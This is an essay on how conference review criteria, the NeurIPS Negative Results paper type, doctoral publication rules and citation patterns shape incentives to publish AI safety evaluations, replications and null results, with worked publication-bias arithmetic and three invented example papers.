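# How academic credit and publication norms shape the supply of AI safety evaluations, replications and negative results

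## Academic credit in machine learning and the kinds of safety evidence at stake

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers, like other scientists, depend on academic credit, which is whatever counts towards a degree, job, grant or promotion. In machine learning, credit comes mainly from papers accepted at a few conferences and from citations to those papers. AI safety research studies whether AI systems deceive people, help them do harm or otherwise behave in ways their makers did not intend, and how to prevent this. Much of its useful work is unglamorous, such as running known tests on a new model, repeating a published experiment or writing up an idea that failed. How much of this work researchers do depends partly on whether it earns them credit.

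### How the field publishes

In machine learning, the usual unit of achievement is the conference paper rather than the journal article, which is the norm in most sciences. The best-known general conferences are the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that these events have outgrown their format, estimates that AI faculty now each publish more than 4.5 conference papers a year, double the rate of a decade earlier.

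The review process is much the same everywhere, and this description follows NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026). Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages. Reviewers, who are other researchers and very often have rival submissions of their own, rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The review is called double-blind because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote the paper and authors never learn who reviewed it. Authors can reply in writing but cannot revise the paper at that stage. An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher, weighs the reviews and replies and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the process, make the final decision.

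A conference's main track publishes ordinary research papers, carries most of the prestige and rejects most submissions. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, each on a single theme, where people present work in progress. Many are non-archival, meaning a paper presented there does not count as a publication, so its authors can still submit it to a main track later.

Authors can reach readers before acceptance by posting a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has checked. NeurIPS allows this while a paper is under review. Acceptance therefore adds mostly credit, along with some checking. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in language-processing papers, asks what conferences are for if preprints are faster and journals often review more strictly.

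Rejected papers tend to disappear from public view. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of every paper it accepts, but makes a rejected paper public only if its authors request this within two weeks. Resubmitting elsewhere is hard because AI research often becomes outdated in under seven months, while the conferences run on a yearly cycle. Chen and colleagues point out that after a first rejection, a paper is often no longer novel enough to be accepted on resubmission.

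Peer review depends on volunteers, and there are not enough of them. ICLR's submissions almost tripled in two years, from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to just under 20,000 in 2026, according to figures cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026). For 2027 ICLR has capped submissions at 20 per author, and CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, has set a limit of 25 (*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, 2026). Reviewers with this much to read probably have little patience for papers whose value takes some explaining, and this is often true of null results and replications.

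### Kinds of safety evidence

An evaluation report gives the results of applying new or existing tests to an AI system. The system cards that companies publish with their new models, listing the tests they ran, are one example. These reports are the most direct evidence about a particular model for an official or company manager deciding whether it is safe enough to release. But a score means little without details of how the testers got it. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes how the choice of models and set-up could change the scores or the ranking. Companies often leave out such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The companies were inconsistent about many of the details, and a few details were missing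 from all three reports. Even a complete report can mislead. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* summarises the 2026 International AI Safety Report as warning that current evaluations often fail to anticipate how a model performs in the real world.

A negative result is a finding that a method did not work or that a widely held belief is false. A null result is a negative result in which the researchers detected no effect. If someone shows that users can easily get around a popular safeguard, the result is negative but not null, because an effect was found. Either kind can give an official reason to stop relying on a safeguard.

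Machine-learning researchers often define "negative result" narrowly. In *Position*, which argues for publishing negative results, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) define one as a failure to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing methods. They separate new methods that fall short from established methods that turn out worse than people thought, and think papers on established methods are easier to publish. Lee also distinguishes between sound experiments that find nothing, bad experiments, and cases where nobody can tell which occurred, because the difference matters to anyone acting on the result.

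Reproduction means rerunning a published study with its original code and data, which can catch mistakes. Advocates of austerity relied on a well-known 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth, but people who tried to repeat the analysis found missing data and calculation errors. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, present this case as a warning to AI policymakers.

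Replication means testing a published claim again with a new implementation, new data or new models. (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams call this "reproducibility"; the sciences use these terms inconsistently.) A replication tells the official whether a finding holds outside the conditions that produced it, which matters a great deal when the finding concerns last year's models. In cancer biology, one eight-year project set out to repeat 193 experiments from prominent papers, completed 50, and found effects 85% smaller on average than the originals. Replication is laborious because replicators often have to rewrite the code from scratch. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field's work on scientific rigour in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* and judged replication "highly understudied".

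Lastly, a failure analysis explains how and why a system, a safeguard or an experiment went wrong. One classic machine learning paper, published by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 1994, is a failure analysis of why recurrent neural networks struggled to learn from events far back in a sequence. An official who knows from a pass rate how often a safeguard fails can use a failure analysis to help guess where it will fail next.

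### The arithmetic of publication bias

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. A small calculation shows what it does. Suppose researchers propose 100 methods for making AI models safer, and 10 of them work. Each method gets one test, which detects 80% of the methods that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that do not. These are the conventional targets in statistics. On average the results look like this:

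| | Passes the test | Fails the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method works | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Method does not work | 4.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Total | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 |

Of the 12.5 apparent successes, 4.5 (36%) are false. If researchers publish only the successes, more than a third of their published results are false, and readers cannot see the 87.5 failures. Colquhoun (2014) worked through the same proportions for candidate drugs in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*.

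Publishing the missing failures would help readers judge how far to trust a success, although 36% of the successes would still be false. A reader who sees all 100 results can count 12.5 passes, allow for the 5% error rate, and estimate that about 10 of the methods work. That reader can then work out that a single pass has about a 64% chance of being true. A reader who sees only the successes can't make this estimate, and may assume that a 5% error rate means 95% of them are sound.

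Hidden failures also do damage over time, because teams that do not know a method has failed try it again. Suppose five teams test each method independently, and a method is published if it passes any of their tests. Nearly all 10 working methods are now published, but so are about 20 of the 90 useless ones, so about two-thirds of the published successes are false.

The general formula comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Write R for the ratio of working to non-working methods (here 10/90), 1 − β for the share of working methods that the test detects, and α for the share of useless ones that it passes. The proportion of successes that are real is then

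(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α),

which gives 64% in the example. Ioannidis then adds a term, u, for bias: the share of would-be failures that researchers manage to present as successes anyway, for instance by choosing after the fact which outcomes to report. If u is only 10%, the false share in the example climbs from 36% to 61%. His own illustration of a field prone to this, back in 2005, was artificial intelligence, where methods were still in flux and people reported only their "best" results.

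The weakest assumption here is that 10 methods in 100 work. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, a reply to Colquhoun, repeats the calculation with other starting points, and the false share drops to about 5% if researchers guess right 55% of the time. Colquhoun accepts that it would be 6% if half the ideas were good, but sees no reason to believe that they are. Nobody knows the figure for safety methods. The 5% error rate looks too low for machine learning, where, as Raff and colleagues complain, researchers often print the higher number in bold and call their method better. Under the original assumptions, 31% of the successes would still be false even if experiments were large enough to detect every working method.

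In *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem of studies going unpublished because they found nothing. He described an extreme case in which journals are full of the 5% of studies that succeeded by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Some literatures look close to that extreme. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to read about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those relying on statistics had only null findings in the abstract. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of ordinary papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that journals had accepted before the results were known. Part of that gap may come from researchers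 choosing the second format for riskier ideas, but probably not all of it.

The direct evidence is thinner for machine learning. The best case Lee cites is a review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims rested on a comparison with a weak baseline. Nobody seems to have done the same count for AI safety methods, but the habit of choosing weak baselines could carry over to them.

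### Three example papers

Three invented papers make it possible to compare how different venues treat this kind of work.

Paper A is a null result. It tests a training method that is meant to reduce deceptive answers, and finds that the method makes no difference in any of three models. How much this result is worth depends on what people believed beforehand. In the table above, 90% of methods are useless to begin with, and a failed test raises the chance that a method is useless to 98% (85.5 out of 87.5). If half of all proposed methods worked, a failed test would raise that chance from 50% to 83%. So Paper A matters most when many people were counting on the method. It also has to address Lee's worry that the method was simply applied badly.

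Paper B replicates a published safety finding on newer models and confirms part of it. If someone retested all 12.5 successes from the table, about 6.4 of the 8 real ones would pass again, but only about 0.2 of the 4.5 false ones would. The false share would fall from 36% to around 3% among methods that pass twice. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007), which extends Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies, shows that this gain requires replications large enough to detect the effect and researchers who report them whichever way they come out. A partial confirmation like Paper B's is also harder to sum up in one line than a clean yes or no.

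Paper C is an evaluation report. It applies existing tests to a newly released model and reports the results, without introducing a new method. An official deciding about that model would want Paper C before the other two. It also goes out of date fastest, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the reviewers finish.

Each of these papers takes months that its authors could have spent on a new method, which Karl and colleagues think would be much more likely to be published. Researchers need a reason to write A, B or C anyway, which might come from a conference, a thesis committee, a journal, an employer or a government. For each of these, the question is who gains from producing A, B or C.

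## What conference reviewers reward: the NeurIPS main track and its Negative Results type

A, B or C would earn the most credit in the main track of a conference such as NeurIPS. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), about the same rate as in earlier years. Decisions mostly followed the reviewers' scores. The program chairs checked many of the exceptions by hand but did not have time to check them all. A replication or null result therefore usually has to score higher than about three-quarters of submissions, many of which offer a new method.

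### The four criteria

Reviewers mark quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), separately from the overall score. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) describes quality as technical soundness, which includes whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. Clarity includes whether an expert could reproduce the results from the text. A careful null result or replication could get full marks for quality and clarity without a new method.

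Significance is harder for a null result to show. Reviewers consider whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work, which a null result never does. They can also give credit for a better understanding of a topic or for unique data, which an evaluation report has if nobody else has tested the model. Another criterion is whether researchers or practitioners are likely to use the ideas. A company might well use a warning that its safeguard fails, but the reviewer has to imagine that use, whereas a paper with a higher benchmark score reports the improvement directly.

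NeurIPS's written rule on originality is probably more generous than many authors expect. It tells reviewers that a paper need not introduce an entirely new method, and that novel insights from evaluating existing methods are "equally valuable". NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) also encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods that reveals limitations or behaviour beyond the scope of the original work, so a plain repeat of the original experiment would not qualify.

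The definitions of the overall scores are less favorable to replications. In its handbook for reviewers, NeurIPS reserves a 5 (accept) for papers with high potential value to at least one sub-area of AI, or moderate-to-high impact on several. Its example of a paper that deserves a 1 (strong reject) is one "with well-known results". Read literally, this description covers a replication that confirms a famous finding. A hurried reviewer might read it that way, though a sensible one would not, because the confirmation itself is new.

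NeurIPS also asks area chairs to correct for reviewers' biases. It warns them that reviewers often treat unfashionable subjects unfairly and that new approaches cannot be expected to match the best existing results at first. Organisers would probably not give this advice if reviewers already judged such papers fairly.

### What influential papers advertise

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), is the best-known study of what machine learning papers present as their merits. The researchers took 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19, and hand-coded the qualities each paper emphasised about its own work, identifying 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%. Only 15% linked the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects.

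These numbers are weaker evidence about reviewers than they look, because Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers and had no rejected papers for comparison. If 96% of rejected papers also emphasize performance, that emphasis doesn't help papers get accepted. But the study does show what successful authors thought their readers wanted, and a null result offers very little of that.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) had already complained about the effects in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They wrote that authors often fail to identify where an improvement comes from, crediting a clever new design when the real cause was more careful tuning of the training settings. They thought rapid progress had encouraged people to let strong results excuse weak arguments. They wanted reviewers to prefer a paper with one simple idea that works and two that don't over a paper that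 gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing them separately, because readers of the first paper learn which idea to use.

*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a more recent case of the same problem. It tested a deepfake detector with extra components for analysing the frequencies in an image, which were supposed to help with compressed video. The researchers trained versions with and without these components in the same way and found no detectable gain. The detector had also seemed to perform worse than it should, but this apparent failure went away when they changed the training recipe. Sloppy comparisons can produce false failures as well as false successes, which is a fair reason for reviewers to be suspicious of both.

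It is unclear how much reviewers contribute to the shortage of negative results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), which describes the field's "chronic allergy" to negative results, attributes the bias to authors not reporting failures and journals not selecting them, and warns that the two causes are hard to separate. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) describes students who hold back negative results because they expect reviewers to reject anything without a record-breaking score. If that belief is what keeps them from submitting, fairer reviewing won't help until they hear about it.

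### The argument over publishing failures

Karl and colleagues blame the shortage on reviewers' reliance on predictive performance. Conferences ask reviewers to judge significance and novelty, which are vague, so it is easy to judge gains in accuracy instead. Karl and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor substitute. They cite a review of machine-learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course, in which researchers found 2,212 relevant studies, examined the 62 most promising, and judged none of the models clinically useful. In several contests on the data-science site Kaggle, the winner's lead was smaller than the random noise in the scoring.

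They also object that effort is wasted when several teams try the same failed idea, and compare the field to a learning algorithm that gets no negative feedback. Rewarding only record scores also favours whoever has the most computing power, which increasingly means companies.

Individual researchers may still have good reason not to publish negative results. Karl and colleagues cite a model by the economist Catherine Bobtcheff and co-authors, who treat publication as a game between competing researchers. In the model, publishing negative results is best for both society and the competitors only when the competition is not winner-takes-all. Researchers who reveal a dead end save their rivals time and so put themselves at a disadvantage in a close race. Academic credit would have to make up for that disadvantage.

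The most serious objection is that failures are numerous and most of them teach little. A success shows that a method can work and gives others a set-up to copy, while a failure rules out only the set-up that someone tried and might be caused by a bug. In the earlier example of 100 safety methods, failures outnumbered apparent successes by seven to one. At that ratio, if every 2025 submission to NeurIPS had been a success and researchers had also written up all the failures, reviewers would have faced more than 170,000 papers.

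Karl and colleagues reply that positive results have the same defects, since a tiny improvement may also depend on one lucky setting. This is true, and a good reason to check both kinds of paper carefully, but it doesn't address the volume or the fact that a sound success is usually more useful than a sound failure. They mostly concede those points. They agree that the average paper with an improvement has more impact, don't want negative results to become the majority, and see little sense in publishing a failure that everyone could have predicted.

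The remaining disagreement is about which failures deserve a paper. As a rough calculation, suppose that writing up and reviewing a failure takes three months of people's time, and that each team that repeats the failed experiment wastes two months. The paper saves time overall if it stops two teams. Most failed ideas would not have attracted two more teams, but an idea that seems obvious to everyone in the field might attract twenty.

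If a company already relies on a safeguard, evidence that it fails is valuable even if no researcher would ever have tested the safeguard again, and this calculation leaves that value out. Karl and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether an established method's failure endangers important applications, but judge a new method's failure mainly by how surprising it is and how well the authors explain it.

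### The 2026 reform

In 2026 NeurIPS began requiring main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types, a change meant to encourage a wider variety of papers (NeurIPS, 2026). Theory papers rest on proofs, and Use-Inspired papers address the needs of a particular real-world application. Concept & Feasibility papers present highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper. Negative Results papers contribute an understanding of a negative result. All other papers are General, the type NeurIPS expected most authors to choose.

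Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper type but interpret the criteria differently for each. Authors and reviewers cannot change a paper's type after submission, and NeurIPS rejects without review any paper submitted under two types at once.

A Negative Results paper has to meet three special requirements, which correspond to three of the four criteria:

- Quality: the authors must go beyond observing that an experiment did not turn out as they hoped. They need a deeper analysis, through rigorous proofs, careful experiments guided by a plausible explanation, or both.
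- Significance: the result must change how researchers approach an important question, or show that they should be approaching it differently. A negative result about something that few people want doesn't count.
- Originality: the result must contradict a popularly held understanding.

NeurIPS illustrates the last requirement with an example about linear classifiers. A linear classifier separates data with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), so it cannot follow a curved boundary between two categories. This result is very important, but a paper that proved it rigorously and explained it clearly would still not meet the requirement, because readers already know it or would not be surprised by it.

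Helpfully, authors do not have to offer a way around the problem they find, so someone who shows that a safeguard fails can leave the repair to others.

NeurIPS gives two papers as good examples. The first is *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), about scores that predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend. Many people want such scores to meet three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. Average scores should be equal across groups among people who go on to reoffend, and also among people who do not.

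Kleinberg and colleagues proved that these conditions almost always conflict. The core of the proof can be shown with two groups of 100 people, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of people who will reoffend. If p is the average score of the reoffenders and q the average score of the others, then 50p + 50q = 50 in the first group, so q = 1 − p. In the second group, 20p + 80q = 20, so q = (1 − p)/4. If p and q have to be the same in both groups, the only solution is p = 1 and q = 0, which means predicting perfectly who will reoffend. Otherwise the conditions are compatible only if both groups reoffend at the same rate. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, so designers have to choose which condition to give up.

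The second model paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016), relies mainly on experiments. It examined why neural networks do well on examples they have never seen. The common view was that something stops networks from simply memorising their training data, either their limited capacity or regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage memorising. Zhang and colleagues gave the training images random labels, which networks could learn only by memorising, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly. With real labels, the same networks did well on new images even with regularisation turned off, so the common view could not explain their success. Zhang and colleagues could only speculate about the actual cause, and NeurIPS counts the negative finding as the paper's main contribution.

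Both are excellent papers, which makes them slightly odd choices for promoting a new category. ICLR gave the paper by Zhang and colleagues a best-paper award in 2017 without a Negative Results type. Both also overturn general beliefs about a whole area, whereas Karl and colleagues think the papers that have the most trouble getting published are those reporting that one promising method didn't work.

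### Why the bar is higher

NeurIPS warns authors of a high bar for significance and originality in only two of its five paper types, Negative Results and Concept & Feasibility. Neither type offers the usual reassurance of a thoroughly tested method that beats its rivals, so it makes sense for reviewers to look for something else. Another reason is probably the number of possible failures, since any abandoned project could become a submission if the bar were low.

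Reviewers also have a statistical reason to be strict about surprising failures. The test described earlier misses 20% of working methods and passes 5% of useless ones. If researchers have good grounds for thinking that a method is 80% likely to work, and it fails this test, there is still a 46% chance that the test missed a real effect (0.16 out of 0.35). For the methods in the earlier table, only 10% of which worked, that chance was about 2%. The more surprising a null result is, the less readers should trust it on its own, so NeurIPS is right to ask for deeper analysis as well as surprise.

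This reasoning holds only if the original optimism was justified. If people believe in a method only because earlier failures went unpublished, the method was less likely to work than they thought, and the null result is more trustworthy than it seems.

NeurIPS asks for surprising negative results, but most failures are expected, so most of the publication bias would remain. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* proposes a milder standard: the question should be important, the experiments rigorous, the conclusion reproducible and the alternative explanations examined, and the result should change either what people understand or what they decide to research next. That standard would admit a sound answer to a question on which nobody had a firm opinion.

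### Papers A, B and C under review

Paper A, the null result on training against deception, is the natural candidate for the Negative Results type, but it would fail as it stands. It reports that the training method made no difference in three models, and NeurIPS rules out bare observations like this. Using three models does reduce the chance that the null result is bad luck. If the test misses a real effect 20% of the time, three independent tests will all miss it less than 1% of the time. But the three experiments share the same code, so a single bug would spoil all three.

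The authors could first reproduce the improvement that the method's inventors reported, using the inventors' model, to show that they are applying the method properly. Then they could look for why the improvement does not carry over. Perhaps the method only discourages deception in situations that resemble the training examples. This might double the work, and the paper would become a failure analysis as well as a null result.

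Even then, acceptance would depend on the method's reputation. If several companies use it and most researchers assume it works, Paper A has a good chance. If it is one of dozens of proposals and few people have adopted it, reviewers can say that the failure is unsurprising. The authors have to choose a type before they see any reviews, and they might do better with General, where NeurIPS sets no explicit requirement of surprise and promises equal respect for insights from existing methods. The risk is that General reviewers, who have no special guidance on null results, compare the paper with new methods that work.

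Paper B, the replication, is a poor fit for the Negative Results type because part of the original finding held up. The part that failed to replicate could qualify, but only if people had expected the finding to apply to newer models and the authors can explain why it doesn't. Otherwise B belongs under General, where its best argument is that it reveals something beyond the scope of the original study.

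A replication that fully confirmed the original finding would be even harder to publish, which is a loss because replication weeds out most false positives. Reviewers who took the original paper at face value were already confident in the finding, so the publication bias that makes replication necessary also leads them to see it as redundant.

Paper C is not a negative result unless its model fails the tests in an unexpected and well-explained way, and under General its data is its only real contribution. NeurIPS would probably direct it to another track in any case. In one of its examples, NeurIPS describes *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (Gu et al., 2025) as a negative result for a real-world application, but assigns it to the separate Evaluations & Datasets Track because its primary focus is experimental evaluation. Some versions of Paper A could also be sent there.

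The review schedule is also a problem for C. In 2026, main-track submissions were due on 6 May and decisions came out on 24 September, 20 weeks later. An official who needed to decide in June whether the model was safe would have had to rely on a preprint.

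## What doctorates, hiring and citation counts reward

Researchers get much of the benefit of an accepted paper later, when a university decides whether to award a doctorate, an employer compares applicants, or colleagues cite the work. Doctoral students run many of the field's experiments, so degree requirements affect whether anyone has time to write up safety evaluations, replications or negative results.

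### Doctoral rules

In China, many universities award a doctorate only to students who have published a set number of papers at approved venues. Computer science departments often rely on the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society that sorts international journals and conferences into classes A, B and C, with NeurIPS and ICML in class A. Under Nankai University's *计算机科学与技术学科博士研究生申请学位应取得的科研论文成果要求*, computer science students need three papers from approved lists before they can defend a thesis, and at least one must be in a journal. They can meet the remaining conditions by collecting five points. A class A paper earns five, a class B paper three and a class C paper one.

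The points depend on the venue, not the kind of work. Paper B, the replication, would earn the same five points as a new method if NeurIPS accepted it, and none if it remained a preprint. The university in effect lets conference reviewers decide whether a replication earns credit, and those reviewers may not favor replications.

Some universities also accept results other than papers. Harbin Institute of Technology's *计算学部关于博士研究生在攻读学位期间取得创新性成果的要求* (2020) requires a journal paper plus either one class A result, two class B results, or one class B and two class C results. Class B includes a signed contribution to an advisory report that national or provincial authorities have adopted, so Paper C, the evaluation report, could count if officials adopted it. Class C includes first prize in a major technical contest, which is close to crediting a leaderboard place. The university can waive these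 requirements for students doing long-term basic research if their supervisor and a committee vouch for the work. Zhejiang University of Technology (2025) lets computing students count open-source software that they lead and maintain, once they have defended it in public. This rule could help students who write software for running safety tests.

Some changes do not make room for slow work. At the University of Science and Technology of China, one class A result was enough under the *信息与智能学部研究生学位授予标准*. The newer *信息与智能学部研究生学位申请要求* also requires a class B result.

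Other countries use similar rules. Doctoral students at Technion, in Israel, must have a first-author paper at an A* conference, according to *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Hungary assesses computer scientists. A* is the top grade in CORE, an Australasian ranking of computing conferences, and covers about 6% of conference papers. A replication published at a conference one grade lower would not meet the requirement.

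Some universities accept a collection of articles as a thesis. *Dissertation as a collection of articles*, from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, allows papers from A* and A conferences if the university approves them in advance and the student is the primary author. Departments can require that a journal or conference has already accepted the articles. A department that allowed manuscripts in preparation would let a student include Paper A, the null result, before it had passed peer review.

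Korean departments keep lists of approved conferences too. Seoul National University's *Top Conference List* includes AAAI, a general AI conference, and CCS, a computer security conference. But the School of Computing at KAIST, a Korean science and technology university, no longer requires students to have a paper at a journal or conference on its lists. Students admitted from 2022 need only their thesis committee's approval, and earlier students can choose which rule to follow. Under KAIST's *Requirement for Ph.D*, students in the robotics programme still need at least one paper from a list of venues.

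If a department drops its publication requirement, or never had one, students who want research jobs still have to compete with people who have more papers. This competition can have much the same effect as a formal requirement.

### Admissions and jobs

Publications can matter before a doctorate begins. Beijing Jiaotong University's *学术型博士考生科研创新能力评价信息表* (2024), a form for applicants to doctorates starting in 2025, has spaces for accepted or published papers and their China Computer Federation (CCF) class, and tells applicants not to list papers still under review. Bar-Ilan University's *PhD studies* requires applicants with foreign degrees to be an author of a full paper at a highly ranked conference or journal. Repeating someone else's experiment is a good way to learn research, and some courses give marks for it, but it helps these applications only if it becomes a paper.

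There is less evidence on hiring. Tapolcai and colleagues convert each researcher's conference papers into "A* equivalents". An A* paper counts as 1, an A paper as 1/3, a B paper as 1/6, a C paper as 1/9 and a paper at an unranked conference as 1/15. On this scale, fifteen replications at unranked conferences count as much as one new method at NeurIPS. The ranking data exclude workshop papers, which many authors list as main-conference papers. In the experience of Tapolcai and colleagues, three A* equivalents give someone a strong chance of a research job abroad, and twelve make them competitive at leading universities.

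Of the 56 researchers in the study with at least twelve A* equivalents, 43 worked abroad, compared with 49 of the 228 who had at least one but fewer than three. This fits the idea that foreign employers reward top conference papers, but doesn't prove it, because the same researchers also publish more of these papers after they move.

In Hungary, grants and doctorates have mostly depended on journal articles, and only three doctoral schools explicitly count good conference papers. The fourth author of one of the century's most influential papers would barely meet the country's minimum standards for a doctorate, because most of that person's publications are conference papers.

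The pace of publication adds to the pressure, and not only in AI. *From Papers to Progress* (Cusati and Brown, 2026) reports that 44% of the 280 researchers whose survey answers it analysed, all in the neighbouring field of software engineering, had published at least eleven papers in three years. One respondent called replication "thankless volunteer work". The respondents volunteered for the survey and were unusually experienced, so the typical researcher probably publishes less. Even so, anyone who spends a year on one careful replication will fall several papers behind colleagues like these.

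### Expected credit per month

A rough calculation shows whether Paper B is a sensible use of a researcher's time. The expected credit per month is

chance of acceptance × value of the venue ÷ months of work.

Suppose a paper at a top main track is worth 100 points and a new method takes six months. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) gives typical acceptance rates of 25% to 35% for the main machine learning and language conferences. At 25%, a paper submitted to up to three conferences in turn has a 58% chance of acceptance (1 − 0.75³), so the new method would earn about 9.6 points a month on average.

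Suppose Paper B takes four months because its authors don't have to invent anything. The table covers different assumptions about where they send it and how reviewers treat it. The values for the less prestigious venues come from Tapolcai and colleagues' weights, which give a second-tier paper 33, and Nankai University's points, which give it 60.

| Paper | Months | Acceptance per round | Acceptance within three rounds | Value | Points per month |
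|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, main track | 6 | 25% | 58% | 100 | 9.6 |
| Paper B, main track, equal treatment | 4 | 25% | 58% | 100 | 14.5 |
| Paper B, main track, sceptical reviewers | 4 | 10% | 27% | 100 | 6.8 |
| Paper B, second tier, Hungarian weights | 4 | 50% | 88% | 33 | 7.3 |
| Paper B, second tier, Nankai points | 4 | 50% | 88% | 60 | 13.1 |
| Paper B, unranked, Hungarian weights | 4 | 50% | 88% | 7 | 1.5 |

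If reviewers treated the two papers equally, Paper B would win because it takes less time. It would lose if it took more than six months, which can happen if the authors have to rewrite all the code. With four months of work on Paper B, the two would tie if each round of reviewers accepted 15% of replications like it.

The value of the venue makes the biggest difference. The chance of acceptance can rise from 58% to 100% at most, and a decent replication can only be done so fast. A lower-ranked venue can cut the paper's value by a factor of three or fifteen, or to nothing under a rule like Technion's. With the Hungarian weights, Paper B would have to be finished in three and a half months to match the new method, even if a second-tier conference were certain to accept it. With Nankai's points, it could take just over six months.

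Tapolcai and colleagues derived their weights from scarcity: A* papers are 6% of all conference papers and papers graded A or better are 17%, a ratio of about 3. They regard the resulting gap between A* and A as a minimum. Nankai's points are a committee's choice. Neither set of weights comes from observing employers, so nobody really knows how employers weigh papers, which matters most to a student. A student who assumes the worst will choose the new method.

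The second-tier rows are also the realistic ones for many replications. Raff and colleagues found that machine learning has no accepted venue for papers on reproducibility, which end up scattered across subfields and specialised conferences.

Research on computing education suggests that the bigger problem is how few replications people write. In a 2016 survey of 73 researchers in that field, 18% had published a replication and 19% had tried and failed, so about half of those who tried succeeded. Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research*, counted only 63 replications among 2,516 papers from 2019 to 2025. That is 2.5%, barely above the previous decade's 2.4%, although a journal in the field published a special issue of replications in 2022. Even if half of all submitted replications were rejected, 63 published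 papers would mean that few were submitted. People in the 2016 survey thought new work was better for winning grants and citations, which may be why most of them had not tried to publish a replication.

### Whether replicable papers get more citations

The best-known evidence suggests that citations don't reward reliability. If researchers mostly cited work that held up, authors would have a reason to be careful and to welcome replications, even if reviewers didn't reward reliability.

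Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the projects published their results, and only 12% of later citations to the nonreplicable papers acknowledged the failed replication.

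Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand were good at guessing which papers would fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may have had similar doubts but accepted weaker evidence because the results were interesting. They could not test this because they had no data on rejected papers.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed their data and disagreed. He objected to their use of Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals the mean. The mean was 438 and the variance 504,639, because a few papers had enormous numbers of citations. He also objected to pooling fields with different citation habits. He then ran pooled regressions in six ways, varying the type of regression, the source of the citation counts, and whether he included a set of medical papers. Papers that failed to replicate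 did not get more citations in any of them, but the results were unstable. One coefficient implied that replicable papers had 2% more citations, others implied 78% more, and one, read in the usual way, would mean 86 times as many.

Raff therefore built a model of how many citations a paper receives each year. For paper *i* in field *f*, the basic yearly rate μ is given by

log μᵢ = b_f + β_f rᵢ,

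where rᵢ is 1 if the paper replicated and 0 if it did not. The term b_f captures how much people in the field cite in general, and β_f captures any reward for replicability. If β_f is zero, replicating makes no difference, and if it is 0.1, replicable papers get about 11% more citations. The model then lets the rate grow or shrink from year to year, possibly after a delay, because some papers fade while others take years to become popular. It replaces the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which allows the variance to be much larger than the mean, and makes extra allowance for years with no citations. It is also hierarchical, which means that the estimates for different fields inform one another.

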